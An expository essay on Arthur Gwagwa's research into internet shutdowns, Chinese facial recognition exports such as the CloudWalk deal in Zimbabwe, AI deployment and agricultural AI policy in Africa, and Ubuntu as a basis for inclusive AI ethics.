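# Arthur Gwagwa on Decolonial AI Governance and Digital Rights in Africa

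## From human rights law to research on internet control and imported surveillance

Arthur Gwagwa is a Zimbabwean human rights lawyer and philosopher of technology. He writes about the power that governments and companies gain over people in Africa through digital systems, and who should set the rules for those systems. His first research in the field documented internet censorship around African elections. In 2018 he turned to the facial recognition that African governments were buying from China, and since then he has worked mostly on the ethics and politics of artificial intelligence (AI). Much of this later work is decolonial, meaning it aims to expose and undo relations of power and knowledge that colonial rule created and that outlived it.

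Gwagwa came to the subject as a lawyer. He is an advocate of the Supreme Court in Zimbabwe and a solicitor in England and Wales, with a background in human rights and refugee law, according to a biography from CIPESA, a group that works on internet policy in East and Southern Africa. From 2015 he worked across sub-Saharan Africa on projects funded by the Open Technology Fund, an American funder of internet freedom work. Some of these taught people about censorship and the tools for getting round it. The fund also gave him a fellowship on "information controls", which he held at Strathmore University in Nairobi. His joint reports with the university's Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Technology Law (CIPIT), where he was a senior research fellow, date from 2016, and in 2018 he was still signing articles as a senior fellow of Strathmore's law school. By 2023 he was a doctoral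 candidate at Utrecht University's Ethics Institute, and his thesis, *Re-imagining African Unity in a Digitally Interdependent World*, is dated 20 December 2024. His post since then is uncertain. In November 2026 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, still listed him as a PhD student among its ethicists, which must be out of date.

### Information controls and the Zimbabwean shutdown of 2019

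Digital rights are human rights, such as privacy, free expression and access to information, as they apply online and to digital systems. Information controls are the technical, legal and other measures that a state or company uses to restrict or monitor what people read, say or share. Internet shutdowns are the most visible of these measures, which also include surveillance and the blocking of single sites. CIPIT's *Information Controls in Kenya & Zimbabwe Elections* (2019) argues for the wider term because "shutdowns" leaves out deliberately slowed connections and directs attention to governments alone, when internet providers and hackers can also exert control. A government's use of digital technology to watch, control or repress its population is usually called digital authoritarianism.

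Zimbabwe's government shut down the internet during protests in January 2019. President Emmerson Mnangagwa had announced a steep rise in fuel prices on 12 January and left for Europe. A three-day strike began on the 14th, protests turned violent, and soldiers and police responded with force that left an estimated 12 people dead, according to Index on Censorship's *Zimbabwe*. The government cut off the whole internet from 15 to 17 January, though access returned briefly on the 16th. A deputy minister said on television that the internet was slow because of congestion. Measurements by the monitoring group NetBlocks confirmed the disruption, according to Nanfuka (2019), in *CIPESA and OpenNet Africa Join Public Call Against Internet Shutdown in Zimbabwe*. CIPIT gives longer dates for the shutdown, 14 to 21 January. The dates probably differ because of what each source counts as a shutdown, since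 WhatsApp, Facebook, YouTube and Twitter remained inaccessible after the total blackout without a virtual private network (software that routes traffic around a block).

Two organisations, Zimbabwe Lawyers for Human Rights and the Media Institute of Southern Africa, went to the High Court. On 21 January Judge Owen Tagu ruled in their favour because the state security minister who had issued the directive had no authority to do so. This narrow ruling left open whether a shutdown would be lawful if parliament gave a minister the power to order one. Denford Halimani, one of the applicants' lawyers, told Index on Censorship that even the president could not switch off the internet under the existing Interception of Communications Act, because the Act grants a power to intercept and does not mention shutdowns. He may be right, but the ruling left the power to intercept in place.

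In March 2024 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights passed a resolution calling on states not to shut down the internet during elections. Wanyama reports in *Can African Commission Resolution 580 Stem Rising Tide of Internet Shutdowns?* that disruptions rose sharply that year and continued in several countries in 2025.

### The fellowship's comparison

For his fellowship, Gwagwa compared Djibouti, Kenya, Zimbabwe, Zambia and Swaziland (now Eswatini). He set out to document each country's information controls and their effects, and to ask whether norms and technology were spreading to these countries from China, Russia and Iran. The second task is much harder, because two governments can pass similar laws without either copying the other, and buying equipment does not show that a government has adopted the seller's ideas.

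*An uneven balance* (Modern Diplomacy, 2017), which matches the fellowship in subject and method, reports results for three of the five countries. Its Zambian section draws on *Zambia* (Xynou, Filastò and colleagues, 2016), a study of the August 2016 election that Gwagwa wrote with colleagues from CIPIT and the Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI), a project that measures censorship. The same group also wrote *The Gambia* (2016), a report on the internet shutdown during that country's presidential election the same year.

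To detect blocking, researchers run software on a network inside the country that requests a long list of websites, then compare the results with those from control points elsewhere. A site that repeatedly fails to load from inside the country but almost never fails from the control points may be blocked. In Zambia the team tested 1,303 websites and found signs of interference with 10. Connections to the sites of the World Economic Forum and the Organization of American States, and to a dating site, failed consistently on the MTN network, while the failure rate from the control points was below 1%. These would be unusual sites for a government to block because of an election. The team found no filtering equipment and no block page, a notice that would have confirmed deliberate censorship.

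The Zambian result was close to negative, and it had limits that OONI has since acknowledged. All of the more than 38,000 measurements came from one network. However, OONI's *Zambia: Social media blocked amid 2021 general elections* documents that social media was blocked during the country's next general election, five years later.

In Zimbabwe, too, the tests found no strong evidence of blocking during the testing period, but the internet was still not free. *An uneven balance* sorts controls into three "generations", a scheme by the researchers Ronald Deibert and Rafal Rohozinski. The first is technical blocking. The second works through law, and in Zimbabwe the state used public order statutes to monitor WhatsApp and Facebook for criticism of the president, the police and the army, which led people to censor themselves. The third leaves access open and competes for public opinion, using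 surveillance and campaigns that discredit or demoralise opponents. Gwagwa had noticed something similar in Zambia before the 2016 vote, when the government was increasing its presence on social media. In Swaziland the state used a cruder method, disrupting networks, mostly through internet providers, when trade unions were active.

Network tests do not detect the second and third generations of controls, as Modern Diplomacy points out, so the claims about them rest on interviews and on reading the law. That makes them harder to check than the Zambian figures, and the accompanying findings do not fully support the description of Zimbabwe's approach as "highly sophisticated". The negative result on blocking was also soon out of date. In August 2018, just after Zimbabwe's general election, OONI's software captured what APC (2018), a network of internet rights groups, called probably its first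 evidence of censorship in the country. The published findings contain little on the spread of norms from China, Russia and Iran, and explain the controls mainly through domestic law and politics.

### The CloudWalk agreement

In March 2018, CloudWalk Technology, a facial recognition company from Guangzhou, signed a framework agreement with Zimbabwe's government, according to Dzoma's *Zimbabwe Government Is Sending Our Faces To China*. (Later accounts give 2017 or 2019, but Dzoma was writing within months of the signing.) The agreement covered a national face database, a financial service network, and security systems for airports and for railway and bus stations, according to Biometric Update's *Zimbabwe govt selects CloudWalk for mass facial recognition project*.

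Gwagwa wrote about the deal the same year with Lisa Garbe, then a research associate at the University of St. Gallen, in *Exporting Repression*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The article begins with what each side would gain. Facial recognition systems learn from examples, so a company with few African faces in its data will build a product that works badly on Africans. CloudWalk would get images of African faces and the government in Harare would get a tool for monitoring its population, but the people in the images would have no part in the deal.

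Gwagwa and Garbe acknowledge that digital identity can serve people well, as in Rwanda, where citizens use an electronic card to obtain birth and marriage certificates online. But the same central database could enable discrimination in a country with Rwanda's history, and governments can choose designs that put state security ahead of users. Tunisia dropped a plan for identity cards whose chip would have encrypted some personal data, protecting it from both fraudsters and the authorities. Law could limit such choices, but fewer than a fifth of African countries had signed up to the African Union's 2014 Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection, known as the Malabo Convention.

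Gwagwa and Garbe ended by discussing redress. When Kenya's opposition leader, Raila Odinga, alleged that hackers had broken into the results system for the 2017 election, he complained to the French government, and the French supplier, OT-Morpho, agreed to an external audit. Google's staff had opposed the company's plans to return to the Chinese search market. Gwagwa and Garbe saw no comparable way to make CloudWalk explain how it stored and used Zimbabweans' facial data. They wanted lawmakers and civil society to press for safeguards, and the human rights initiatives that already assessed telecom operators to monitor Chinese software companies too.

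It is hard to establish what CloudWalk has delivered since. In 2022 Biometric Update's *CloudWalk has Zimbabwean's face biometrics, but trust in voter roll still lacking* described slow progress towards a database of all registered voters, with the company getting access to their digitised faces in return for building the infrastructure. A report from Global Voices, an international network of bloggers and journalists, describes CloudWalk's part in a larger police surveillance grid. In 2020 the government spent $20 million on the grid's first phase with Huawei, under a $100 million contract that was to end in 2025, and CloudWalk and Hikvision were to supply the facial recognition. According to the report, CloudWalk was already harvesting data by then. In 2023 Biometric Update's *Zimbabwe govt faces criticism over biometric surveillance project for new smart city* covered a later plan for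 Zim Cyber City, a $500 million development outside Harare, where activists feared that facial recognition would help the state identify dissenters.

So the deal survived, and the monitoring half of the exchange grew. The evidence for the training half is weaker. Access to faces is well documented, but it does not show that CloudWalk's products improved because of them, or that Zimbabwean data went into systems for sale elsewhere. Public scrutiny might have settled the question. Africa Portal's *Zimbabwe's Big Brother technology is a threat to digital rights* complains that the media and civil society in Zimbabwe never properly investigated the agreement.

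### From one deal to a pattern of data acquisition

Five years after the article with Garbe, Townsend and Gwagwa (2023), in *Authoritarian Alliances and the Politicking of Data in Africa*, widened the question from one company to how foreign states working with African governments acquire personal data. They describe a form of regulatory arbitrage, in which foreign actors arrange their business so that it falls under the weakest available rules. An African government may welcome this because it can use the same data for election campaigns or to track opponents, which gives both sides a reason to keep data protection weak.

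In the note, Townsend and Gwagwa cite reports of mass biometric data collection in 23 African countries with largely inadequate safeguards. They also cite work by the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues, who counted 201 Chinese export deals for facial recognition and found that 45% of China's facial recognition exports went to authoritarian states and weak democracies. Townsend and Gwagwa call that share staggering, but on its own it is not, since 55% went to other countries. The comparison with the United States is stronger evidence, because American trade links are concentrated on mature democracies, while autocracies and weak democracies are much more likely than mature democracies to import their AI from China.

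The argument here draws on history in a way that it had not in 2018. Several African countries inherited colonial laws that permit surveillance and criminalise legitimate conduct in the name of public order or morality, and Townsend and Gwagwa connect the Belgian identity cards of colonial Rwanda with the genocide of 1994. On this view, imported cameras strengthen forms of monitoring that citizens already knew. This is an early form of the decolonial argument in Gwagwa's later work. It also complicates the charge against China, because some of the laws involved are a European legacy.

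The Malabo Convention had come into force by the time the note appeared. In Townsend and Gwagwa's view, governments were slow to ratify it and put political interests ahead of security. The note calls for research but does not test any of this itself. It proposes, for example, comparing countries that lack data protection laws, such as Mozambique and South Sudan, with countries that have them, such as Ghana and Kenya.

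### African demand and the effects of Chinese exports

In DFRLab's *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?*, Harvard researcher Bulelani Jili argues that African officials seek out these systems for their own reasons, chiefly public security and a shortage of digital infrastructure, and that Chinese firms often go along with their hosts' ambitions. Much of the writing on this trade treats China as the driving force and Africa as passive, which Jili thinks is a serious distortion. Price and credit also matter, and in Kenya soft loans from China's Export-Import Bank made the equipment affordable. Zimbabwe fits Jili's account fairly well. According to Identity Week's *Chinese facial ID firm targets Africa*, a CloudWalk director said the government had come to Guangzhou wanting a whole package of infrastructure and technology, not just facial recognition.

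This weakens the picture of African countries as laboratories for Beijing and the idea that authoritarian norms travel with the hardware. Jili (2025), in *Digital Sovereignty in Postcolonial Africa*, adds that a country's type of regime is a poor predictor of whether it buys surveillance technology. But Gwagwa and Garbe's main worry does not depend on a Chinese master plan, because a government that wants to watch its opponents is more dangerous with a camera network than one that had to be talked into buying it. Jili also warns against romanticising African choice, and argues that a government that hands police functions to a company like Huawei, hoping to strengthen the state, may give up part of its sovereignty.

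The best evidence on whether the technology increases repression comes from *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, a statistical study of Huawei's transfers to Africa. The continent has received nearly half of Huawei's transfers worldwide, and 81% of the African share went to autocracies. In those autocracies, the transfers led to more digital surveillance, internet shutdowns and targeted repression. In democracies, they may have slightly reduced human rights abuses, though that estimate is less stable.

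This strongly supports one part of Gwagwa and Garbe's case and is a reason to rethink another. The same company's equipment had different effects under different institutions, as one would expect if safeguards matter as much as they say. But a study of Huawei alone cannot show whether the equipment's Chinese origin matters, because that would require knowing what happens when an autocracy buys comparable systems from a French or American firm.

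It is also not obvious that Western vendors are easier to hold to account. Gwagwa and Garbe wrote only that there "might at least be some way" to do it. In their Kenyan example, the company agreed to an audit after one of the country's most powerful politicians complained, but an ordinary citizen whose face is in a police database has no such access. Their Google example concerns a product for China. Etisalat, one of the telecom operators they describe as already under human rights scrutiny, is from the United Arab Emirates, which suggests that such scrutiny can reach firms from undemocratic countries too.

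The spyware trade weakens the contrast further. African Arguments' *AI and the New Machinery of African Repression* names NSO Group, Cellebrite and firms linked to Intellexa, none of them Chinese, as companies whose tools have turned up in African and Middle Eastern political cases. CIPIT records the allegation that the British firm Cambridge Analytica tried to shape opinion in Kenya and Nigeria. A free press and independent courts in a vendor's home country do give critics more places to complain, but this advantage is modest and usually helps after the harm has occurred.

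### AI surveillance in Africa in 2025 and 2026

Purchases have grown well beyond the scale of the CloudWalk agreement. In March 2026 the Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre, and the African Digital Rights Network reported that at least 11 African governments had spent a total of more than $2 billion on AI surveillance for "smart cities". According to African Arguments' account of the figures, Nigeria had spent over $470 million, Mauritius $456 million and Kenya $219 million. The list also includes Zimbabwe and Zambia, which brings the number of countries from Gwagwa's fellowship on it to three out of five. Chinese firms and banks supply or finance much of the equipment. Mauritius is a small and fairly democratic island state, so its place among the biggest spenders supports Jili's remark about regime type.

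Governments justify the spending as a way to fight crime. The researchers found little evidence that the cameras reduce crime, and Bencherif reports in *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* that they found cameras clustered in neighbourhoods where opposition parties organise and protests have taken place. A cluster in a city centre could be there because of the crowds and shops, but that explanation is less convincing if the cameras don't reduce crime.

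Many citizens do not know that these systems exist. African Arguments cites a 2025 report by the Atlantic Council and Paradigm Initiative, a digital rights group, which found at least one biometric system in each of 49 African countries. In one sample, only 38% of people knew that their government had bought biometric, facial recognition or AI systems. This matters for the remedy that Gwagwa and Garbe proposed, because civil society cannot press for safeguards on purchases it does not know about.

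Townsend and Gwagwa list Kenya among the countries with a data protection law, but its experience suggests that legislation alone is not enough. African Arguments reports that, according to Amnesty International, the authorities and allied groups used surveillance, online intimidation and disinformation against the protest movement in 2024 and 2025. Amnesty linked the crackdown to at least 128 deaths and more than 3,000 arrests.

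## AI deployment in Africa and the research agenda for agriculture

In 2020 and 2021 Gwagwa published three papers, each with different co-authors, on how uses of AI other than surveillance could benefit Africans. All three start from the concern that African countries might adopt AI widely without making most people better off. For example, if a bank starts using an algorithm to decide who gets a loan, a woman who trades informally and has no bank account gains nothing, and she may be worse off if the bank now relies only on the algorithm.

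Gwagwa and his co-authors use "inclusion" to mean improving the terms on which people take part in society, here both in sharing AI's benefits and in setting its rules. They never formally define the word, but their questions about farming make its meaning fairly clear. For example, they ask whether AI would give women a better position in agricultural markets and who should own the data that a company collects on a farm.

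### The 2020 review of deployments

Gwagwa, Kraemer-Mbula and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Deployments in Africa*, reviewed journal articles, books, conference papers and reports from industry and international bodies. They also drew on case studies that their research network, Open African Innovation Research, had carried out since 2015, but the article contains no new measurements. In the opening sentence, they admit a "dearth of data" on AI in Africa and describe much of the available information as anecdotal.

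Gwagwa and his co-authors chose their topics by comparing two lists. One was the legal scholar Ryan Calo's list of AI policy problems, written with rich countries in mind, and the other was Matthew Smith and Sujaya Neupane's list of risks in developing countries. Both included fairness, privacy and jobs. Gwagwa and his co-authors kept fairness and jobs but set privacy and surveillance aside, because they were less sure that these needed distinctly African policies. The choice is odd because Gwagwa had written two years earlier about the CloudWalk deal, which was about a shortage of African faces in training data.

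The article describes AI deployments in several fields. Hello Tractor, a company that worked with IBM's researchers, ran a platform on which Nigerian farmers could order a tractor on demand. Google's laboratory in Accra was experimenting with algorithms small enough to run on a mobile phone. UN Global Pulse, a United Nations data project, tested language software on Somali social media and on Ugandan radio, where it looked for signs of coming conflict. The article also mentions uses in medical diagnosis, wildlife conservation, water management and financial services. It does not report how many farmers got a tractor through the platform or whether their harvests improved.

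The hoped-for benefits of AI in Africa were better health, food supply, education and preparation for climate change. Gwagwa and colleagues weigh these against the poor fit of systems designed elsewhere, some governments' use of AI to control citizens, and foreign ownership. They cite a 2018 study of East African start-ups that found 90% of the funding had gone to foreign founders.

Gwagwa and his co-authors argue that policymakers need to attend to gender equity, cultural and linguistic diversity, and shifts in the labour market. Their best example on gender comes from Uganda, where many women cannot open a bank account because they lack identity papers or utility bills. Without an account they leave no financial records, so an algorithm that learns from such records will not identify them as borrowers. The barriers to opening an account are well documented, but the effect on lending is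 a plausible inference, as the article gives no example of a Ugandan lender whose algorithm excluded women in this way.

The article's language example is Masakhane, a volunteer community that builds translation systems for African languages. By February 2020, its more than 140 members from 17 African countries had published 35 sets of translation results covering over 29 languages. The article also repeats an estimate that 17% of the world's languages have too little text online to train such systems. That figure must be far too low, because Africa alone has more than 2,000 languages, few of which have much text online.

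The argument about labour concerns robots that pick crops and pull weeds. Farms of two hectares or less make up 40% of farmland in sub-Saharan Africa, and farm wages are low, so owners have less reason to buy robots there than in rich countries. Gwagwa and his co-authors conclude that AI could do substantially less harm to farm labour in the region. The prediction is reasonable but weakest for the other 60% of farmland, where farms are larger and robots are more likely to pay for themselves.

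The policy advice to governments is thin by comparison. It is mainly to be aware of these matters and to consult the ethics recommendation that UNESCO, the United Nations' education and culture agency, was then drafting, both of which a government could say it had done without changing anything.

### The study of responsible AI

*Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Sub-Saharan Africa*, a 2020 report by Gwagwa, Kachidza and colleagues, covers similar topics. It is a desk study that relies on readiness rankings, a UNESCO survey and industry reports, and it describes no search method or interviews of its own. It examines innovation, capacity building, policy and infrastructure in light of principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. "Responsible" here means roughly that the use of AI is ethical, transparent and accountable.

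Of the 32 African countries that answered UNESCO's survey, 21 treated AI as a national development priority, but most of the report's findings are about shortages. Global companies had the money, data and computing power that African governments and start-ups lacked. Only 45% of people in sub-Saharan Africa had a mobile phone in 2018, and many of the phones were too old for demanding apps. Computer science departments seldom worked with other departments, though AI projects also need lawyers and social scientists. The report also found a lively community of researchers. In 2019, 26 countries hosted their own events under a programme run by Deep Learning Indaba, which also holds an annual machine learning meeting.

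In the report, Gwagwa and colleagues warned against a "cookie cutter" approach, in which African countries adopt systems from the Global North unchanged. Companies supplied most of the funding, and the team thought dependence on outside funders could let in an outside agenda, so it recommended a wider mix of sources. Two co-authors had ties to an outside funder themselves, which shows how hard the advice was to follow but does not discredit the findings. Matthew Smith worked at Canada's International Development Research Centre, which had launched the CA$20 million AI4D (artificial intelligence for development) Africa programme with Sweden's aid agency. Kathleen Siminyu was the programme's regional coordinator.

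The report ends by proposing that African countries make rules for AI together, as European countries do, and that researchers write a road map for each sector.

### The road map for agriculture

Agriculture came first. Gwagwa, Kazim and colleagues (2021), in *Road map for research on responsible artificial intelligence for development (AI4D)*, point out that it employs about 54% of workers in sub-Saharan Africa, against 1.3% on farms in the United States. They also chose it because they think it reflects African values and customs better than any other sector. In many villages farming is bound up with births, marriages and funerals, so a machine that replaces shared work may also remove an occasion for people to depend on each other. (Gwagwa's appeal to Ubuntu, the idea that a person is a person through other persons, belongs to a larger argument about AI ethics.)

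Ownership is the most concrete risk to smallholders. Companies such as Bayer-Monsanto and John Deere already dominate seeds, pesticides or machinery, and farm data would strengthen them further. Biased data could also worsen the position of women, who make up nearly half of agricultural workers but often lack equal title to land and cannot get loans. Intensive production could exhaust the soil and drive subsistence farmers into cities. The paper warns against this "second wave of displacement" and compares it with colonial rule, when the authorities moved families from good land to dry land.

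The road map is inconsistent about jobs. It repeats the 2020 argument that robots threaten African farm workers less than others, yet it also warns of the decimation of rural employment. The two claims could be true of different farms, but the paper does not specify which.

The research it recommends covers ten areas:

| Area | What researchers should do |
|---|---|
| Logistics | List the services that use algorithms to organise farm work, with their locations, abilities and problems. Assess whether automated decisions could make schemes that distribute seed and fertiliser fairer and less corrupt. |
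| Food production | Look for uses beyond crop disease, such as animal health, and ask how they would affect the skills and training of vets and crop scientists. |
| Satellite and location data | Establish who owns the data, which rules apply and whether smallholders benefit. |
| Climate | Find ways to get timely local information on droughts and floods to farmers, and study other uses of prediction, such as harvest forecasts. |
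| Ethics and social impact | Settle who should study new ethical questions, and which human rights, environmental and cultural assessments should come before automation. |
| Gender | Trace how biased data harms women in farming and which policies would correct it. |
| Labour | Test whether heavy automation lowers demand for workers and raises inequality in farming, and how the sector is preparing. |
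| Capacity | Find out what helps or stops engineers working with other professions, and map funding streams, budgets and the universities involved. |
| Trade | Work out the legal, ethical and regulatory conditions for access to global value chains. |
| Data | Develop rules on ownership and use that balance access with privacy, drawing on the European Union's Open Data Directive. |

Gwagwa and colleagues call their research agenda "a road map and not the road itself" and leave the detail to each country. That is fair, since Rwanda and Nigeria need different plans. But they set no deadlines or measures of success and seldom say who should do the work. A few items can be checked, such as whether someone has produced the list of logistics services, but most are too open-ended to tell five years later whether a country followed them.

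### A crop disease tool on the road map

Crop disease detection by phone illustrates what a developer would have to do under the road map. A farmer photographs a leaf, and a neural network trained on labelled photographs names the likely disease, ideally early enough to treat the plant before the disease spreads. The paper describes a Kenyan start-up's system, built with Google's free TensorFlow software, that reached 94% accuracy after ten passes through its training images and could exceed 99% with fine-tuning. These figures are of little use to a farmer, because a network can do well on clear photographs and much worse on blurred ones taken in poor light, and the paper gives no results from working farms.

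The developer would need labelled photographs of local crops and an agreement about who owns them. The road map raises the question of whether farmers should own the data collected on their farms, but does not specify what ownership would allow them to do, such as sell the pictures or have them deleted. The model would also have to be small enough to run on an ordinary phone, which is why the Google experiments in Accra mattered.

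A woman needs a phone to get a crop disease diagnosed, and without credit she may be unable to buy the treatment. The company behind the diagnostic tool may also sell the treatment. Apollo Agriculture, a Kenyan firm mentioned in the paper, used satellite and other data to detect pests and diseases, and also offered farmers finance, seed and fertiliser. This combination could meet a smallholder's needs, but it could also tie her to one supplier.

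Before the tool spread, someone would also have to assess its effects on the environment, local customs and the people who now advise farmers. The road map favours a role for independent universities in the region. It sets no threshold for how bad the results would have to be before a government stopped the project, and without one an assessment can become a formality.

### AI policy since 2021

The policy gap these papers described has partly closed. In 2020 only Mauritius had a fully formal national AI strategy. Asiegbu and Okolo (2024), in *How AI is impacting policy processes and outcomes in Africa*, counted seven countries with national programmes. The OECD's *AI governance in Africa*, which draws on a March 2026 workshop in Nairobi, lists 16 or 17, depending on whether Lesotho is counted, since its table shows Lesotho both as having a strategy and as still developing one. Most African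 countries still have none. Whitehead (2026), in *Zimbabwe's Cabinet Approves National AI Charter*, reports that Zimbabwe's cabinet approved a charter of ethical principles in November 2026 to guide the country's 2026–2030 strategy.

The 2020 article listed 17 countries with comprehensive data protection laws. By 2025 there were more than 40, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *AI in Africa* (2025). There is little binding law on AI itself. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, found mainly "soft law", meaning strategies and policies that courts cannot enforce. Having a strategy is also not a measure of a country's ability. South Africa ranked second in Africa for government AI readiness in 2020, but Williams (2026) reports in *Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda publish national AI plans* that it was still at the framework stage in December 2026.

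Collective rule-making has also moved forward. The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) has fifteen action areas. Whitehead (2026) reports in *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy* that the Community's ministers had a draft regional strategy before them in November 2026. Gwagwa's early papers may have had some influence on the continental strategy. Its sentence about the benefits and risks of AI being "readily apparent" in African settings appears word for word in the 2020 article. Its phrase about organisations lacking "data-management protocols" closely matches one in the responsible AI report, though both may come from a common source.

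On farming, however, the strategy is mostly about adoption. It names agriculture among its top three sectors and sets "widespread adoption" as a goal, to be achieved by sharing examples and designating centres of excellence. It mentions raising awareness of risks and has a separate section on gender and inclusion. But its recommendations on agriculture do not address the road map's questions about who owns farm data or which tasks people should keep. AlgeriaTech, a trade site, describes 2025 and 2026 as a first phase for laying foundations, with a review in 2027, so it is too early to judge results.

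### African languages and farming in 2025 and 2026

Language tools have improved considerably. According to the OECD, Masakhane has developed open benchmarks, or standard tests, covering over 100 African languages. Nigeria is developing Atlas, a model for the country's three major languages and Nigerian-accented English, and Egypt's Karnak already processes government documents in Arabic. Karnak is weak evidence of progress on the original problem, because Arabic has far more text online than most African languages. Commercial models still learn from too little African data, so the early concern still holds, though it now applies more to the hundreds of smaller languages than to the largest ones.

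The best sign of progress in farming is a set of small projects. *Enhancing Africa's agriculture and food systems through responsible and gender inclusive AI* (2025) describes ten that received grants from a research network under AI4D Africa, the programme that had supported the road map. One in Uganda aimed to scale up smartphone tools for early detection of crop disease, and one in Tanzania worked on diagnosis from crop images. The network's targets were at least 100 farmers per project and a 20% improvement in yield or disease detection. Unlike most of the road map, these targets are specific enough to check, but they do not measure whether the projects included the poorest farmers.

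Participants at the Nairobi workshop saw much the same obstacles that Gwagwa and his co-authors had listed. Soil, weather and market data are scattered, on paper or in formats that AI systems cannot use, and institutions are reluctant to share it. The OECD adds that smallholders are seldom willing or able to pay for AI advice, and that they tend to trust it only when it comes through people they know, such as cooperatives or extension officers, who advise farmers in person. The road map had mostly missed both points, which probably matter more for the crop disease tool than a small gain in accuracy. However, these are the views of officials and experts from 12 countries, and surveys of farmers might show something different.

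If farmers cannot pay, the money must come from elsewhere, and the worry about outside funding has become more pressing. The 2020 report had praised South Africa's Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research as a national initiative with state funding. Google now funds it too, according to CIPESA (2025), and the Gates Foundation has put $17.5 million into a Rwandan centre for spreading AI in health, agriculture and education. It is harder to establish whether these funders change what researchers study. The mapping of budgets and funding streams that the road map proposed would have helped.

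The prediction about farm robots remains largely untested, as the recent sources cover data, advice and language but contain no figures on farm jobs lost or gained. There is also little sign that farmers regularly help set the rules. CIPESA found that governments in many countries often sideline civil society on AI policy. *The sociology of artificial intelligence development and utilisation in Africa* (2026) still recommends, in general terms, that farmers help design tools for climate advice.

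## Ubuntu as a basis for including Africa in AI ethics

The road map for agriculture asked who should own farm data and who should set the rules, but it offered no ethical theory for answering. A year later Gwagwa and two of his co-authors on the road map proposed one. Gwagwa, Kazim and Hilliard (2022), in *The role of the African value of Ubuntu in global AI inclusion*, argue that the usual principles of AI ethics will only work for sub-Saharan Africa if an African ethic helps people to apply them. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

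1. Sub-Saharan Africa supplies AI with raw materials and data, but Africans have little say in how it develops.
2. Published principles for ethical AI use much the same words, but their authors disagree about what the words mean and how to apply them.
3. Most of those authors work in rich countries, so the principles tend to carry those countries' values.
4. Including Africa therefore takes an ethic that guides how people apply the principles.
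5. Ubuntu can be that ethic, because it describes virtues, procedures and outcomes to aim for.

The paper's example of a raw material is Congolese cobalt, which it links to computer chips, though most cobalt goes into batteries. For the disagreement about principles, Gwagwa and his co-authors rely on a survey by Anna Jobin and colleagues, which found that guidelines agree on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but differ on why these matter, whom they bind and how to carry them out. The claim about authorship has held up well. Kinfe Yilma (2025) writes in *Ethics of AI in Africa* that recent comprehensive surveys of AI ethics guidelines identified none from African organisations.

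The European framework AI4People takes justice to include righting past wrongs and sharing AI's benefits fairly. Gwagwa and colleagues do not dispute this, but they want instructions for including the people whose resources powered earlier industrial revolutions. They also worry that companies use high-level principles to avoid regulation.

The argument is weakest where it moves from the exclusion of Africans to Ubuntu in particular. If Africans had no part in writing the rules, the obvious remedy is to include them, and they might then prefer human rights law or a religious ethic. The paper partly accepts this, since it calls for Africans to be asked explicitly on what terms they wish to take part, and it praises Canada for acknowledging historical injustices to the First Nations. It also gives a more modest reason for choosing Ubuntu, that a value from the world's poorest region would have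 practical and symbolic benefits even though communitarian ethics exist elsewhere.

### Exclusion between and within countries

The 2022 paper formally defines "inclusion", which the earlier papers did not. It means improving the terms on which people take part in society, and improving the ability, opportunity and dignity of people disadvantaged because of their identity. Access alone does not meet this definition, because a farmer with a free app but no say over her data has joined the digital economy on poor terms.

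Gwagwa and colleagues write that Africans are excluded at the continental level because the data behind products such as facial recognition under-represent them, and because African countries often lack the means to use their own data. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Gwagwa writes that commercial gender recognition tools make the most errors on dark-skinned women and the fewest on light-skinned men. Gwagwa and colleagues blame the exclusion on the distance between designers and the communities that live with their systems, and on a Western habit of treating ethics as the protection of individuals' private choices.

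The paper sorts people within countries by how they appear in data. The uncounted are in no database. The unaccounted have a weaker digital presence, perhaps because they are poor, so the data only partly represent them. The discounted are in the databases, but companies and governments ignore them because they have too little money to be of interest.

This is the most useful part of the paper, because the groups need different remedies. Collecting more data could help people who are missing from it, but would do nothing for the discounted, because nobody with a budget cares what their records show. The scheme also overlooks people who are safer uncounted, as Gwagwa's own work on the CloudWalk agreement suggests. A national face database would count nearly everyone in Zimbabwe, on terms few would choose.

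### The workshops in Ghana and Tunisia

Some of the paper's evidence for what Africans want comes from workshops that UN Global Pulse held in Ghana and Tunisia, which Gwagwa attended. The paper reports a unanimous view that Africa could learn from the Global North's mistakes by settling on values before developing the technology. Participants also wanted humans to keep control of technology. In Ghana they argued that African countries should define their own ethical values, so that regulation could reflect each country's culture and religion.

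*AI for humanitarian action*, by Pizzi, Romanoff and Engelhardt, gives an account from Global Pulse's side, with a different emphasis. Global Pulse's consultations between 2018 and 2020 included a practical workshop in Ghana on frameworks for ethical AI, a session in Tunis on AI and privacy in the Global South, and others in Uganda, Geneva and Berlin. Participants across all of them broadly agreed that human rights should be the basis of AI governance, because human rights law binds states and gives people a way to complain. Ethics would fill gaps and raise standards above the legal minimum.

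The two accounts are compatible, since people can want both African values and human rights, and the African sessions may have differed from those in Europe. But the 2022 paper says little about human rights as a baseline, which matters when a community and one of its members disagree.

### What Ubuntu means

Ubuntu is a Zulu term, usually explained by the saying that a person is a person through other persons. The paper pairs it with a line from the Kenyan philosopher John Mbiti, "I am, because we are". The idea is both an account of what people are, in which nobody becomes a full person alone, and an account of how they should live. Following the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, Gwagwa and colleagues describe good communal relationships as a combination of identifying with others and showing solidarity with them. In some versions personhood must be earned, and Yilma points out that this requires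 actively seeking harmony with the community, so leaving other people alone is not enough.

Utilitarianism judges an act by its effect on everyone's total wellbeing. The paper cites Metz's view that utilitarianism recommends some acts that common African moral beliefs condemn, but gives no example. One would be betraying a friend for a slightly larger benefit to strangers. A utilitarian has to approve of the betrayal if it produces more total wellbeing, whereas Ubuntu treats the friendship itself as morally important.

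Gwagwa and colleagues stress that Ubuntu "resonates" with the golden rule, which tells people to treat others as they would want to be treated. This resemblance helps their case that people elsewhere could accept Ubuntu. Ubuntu differs, however, in asking for a continuing relationship and, usually, some discussion. Two strangers who never meet again can follow the golden rule, each consulting only their own wishes.

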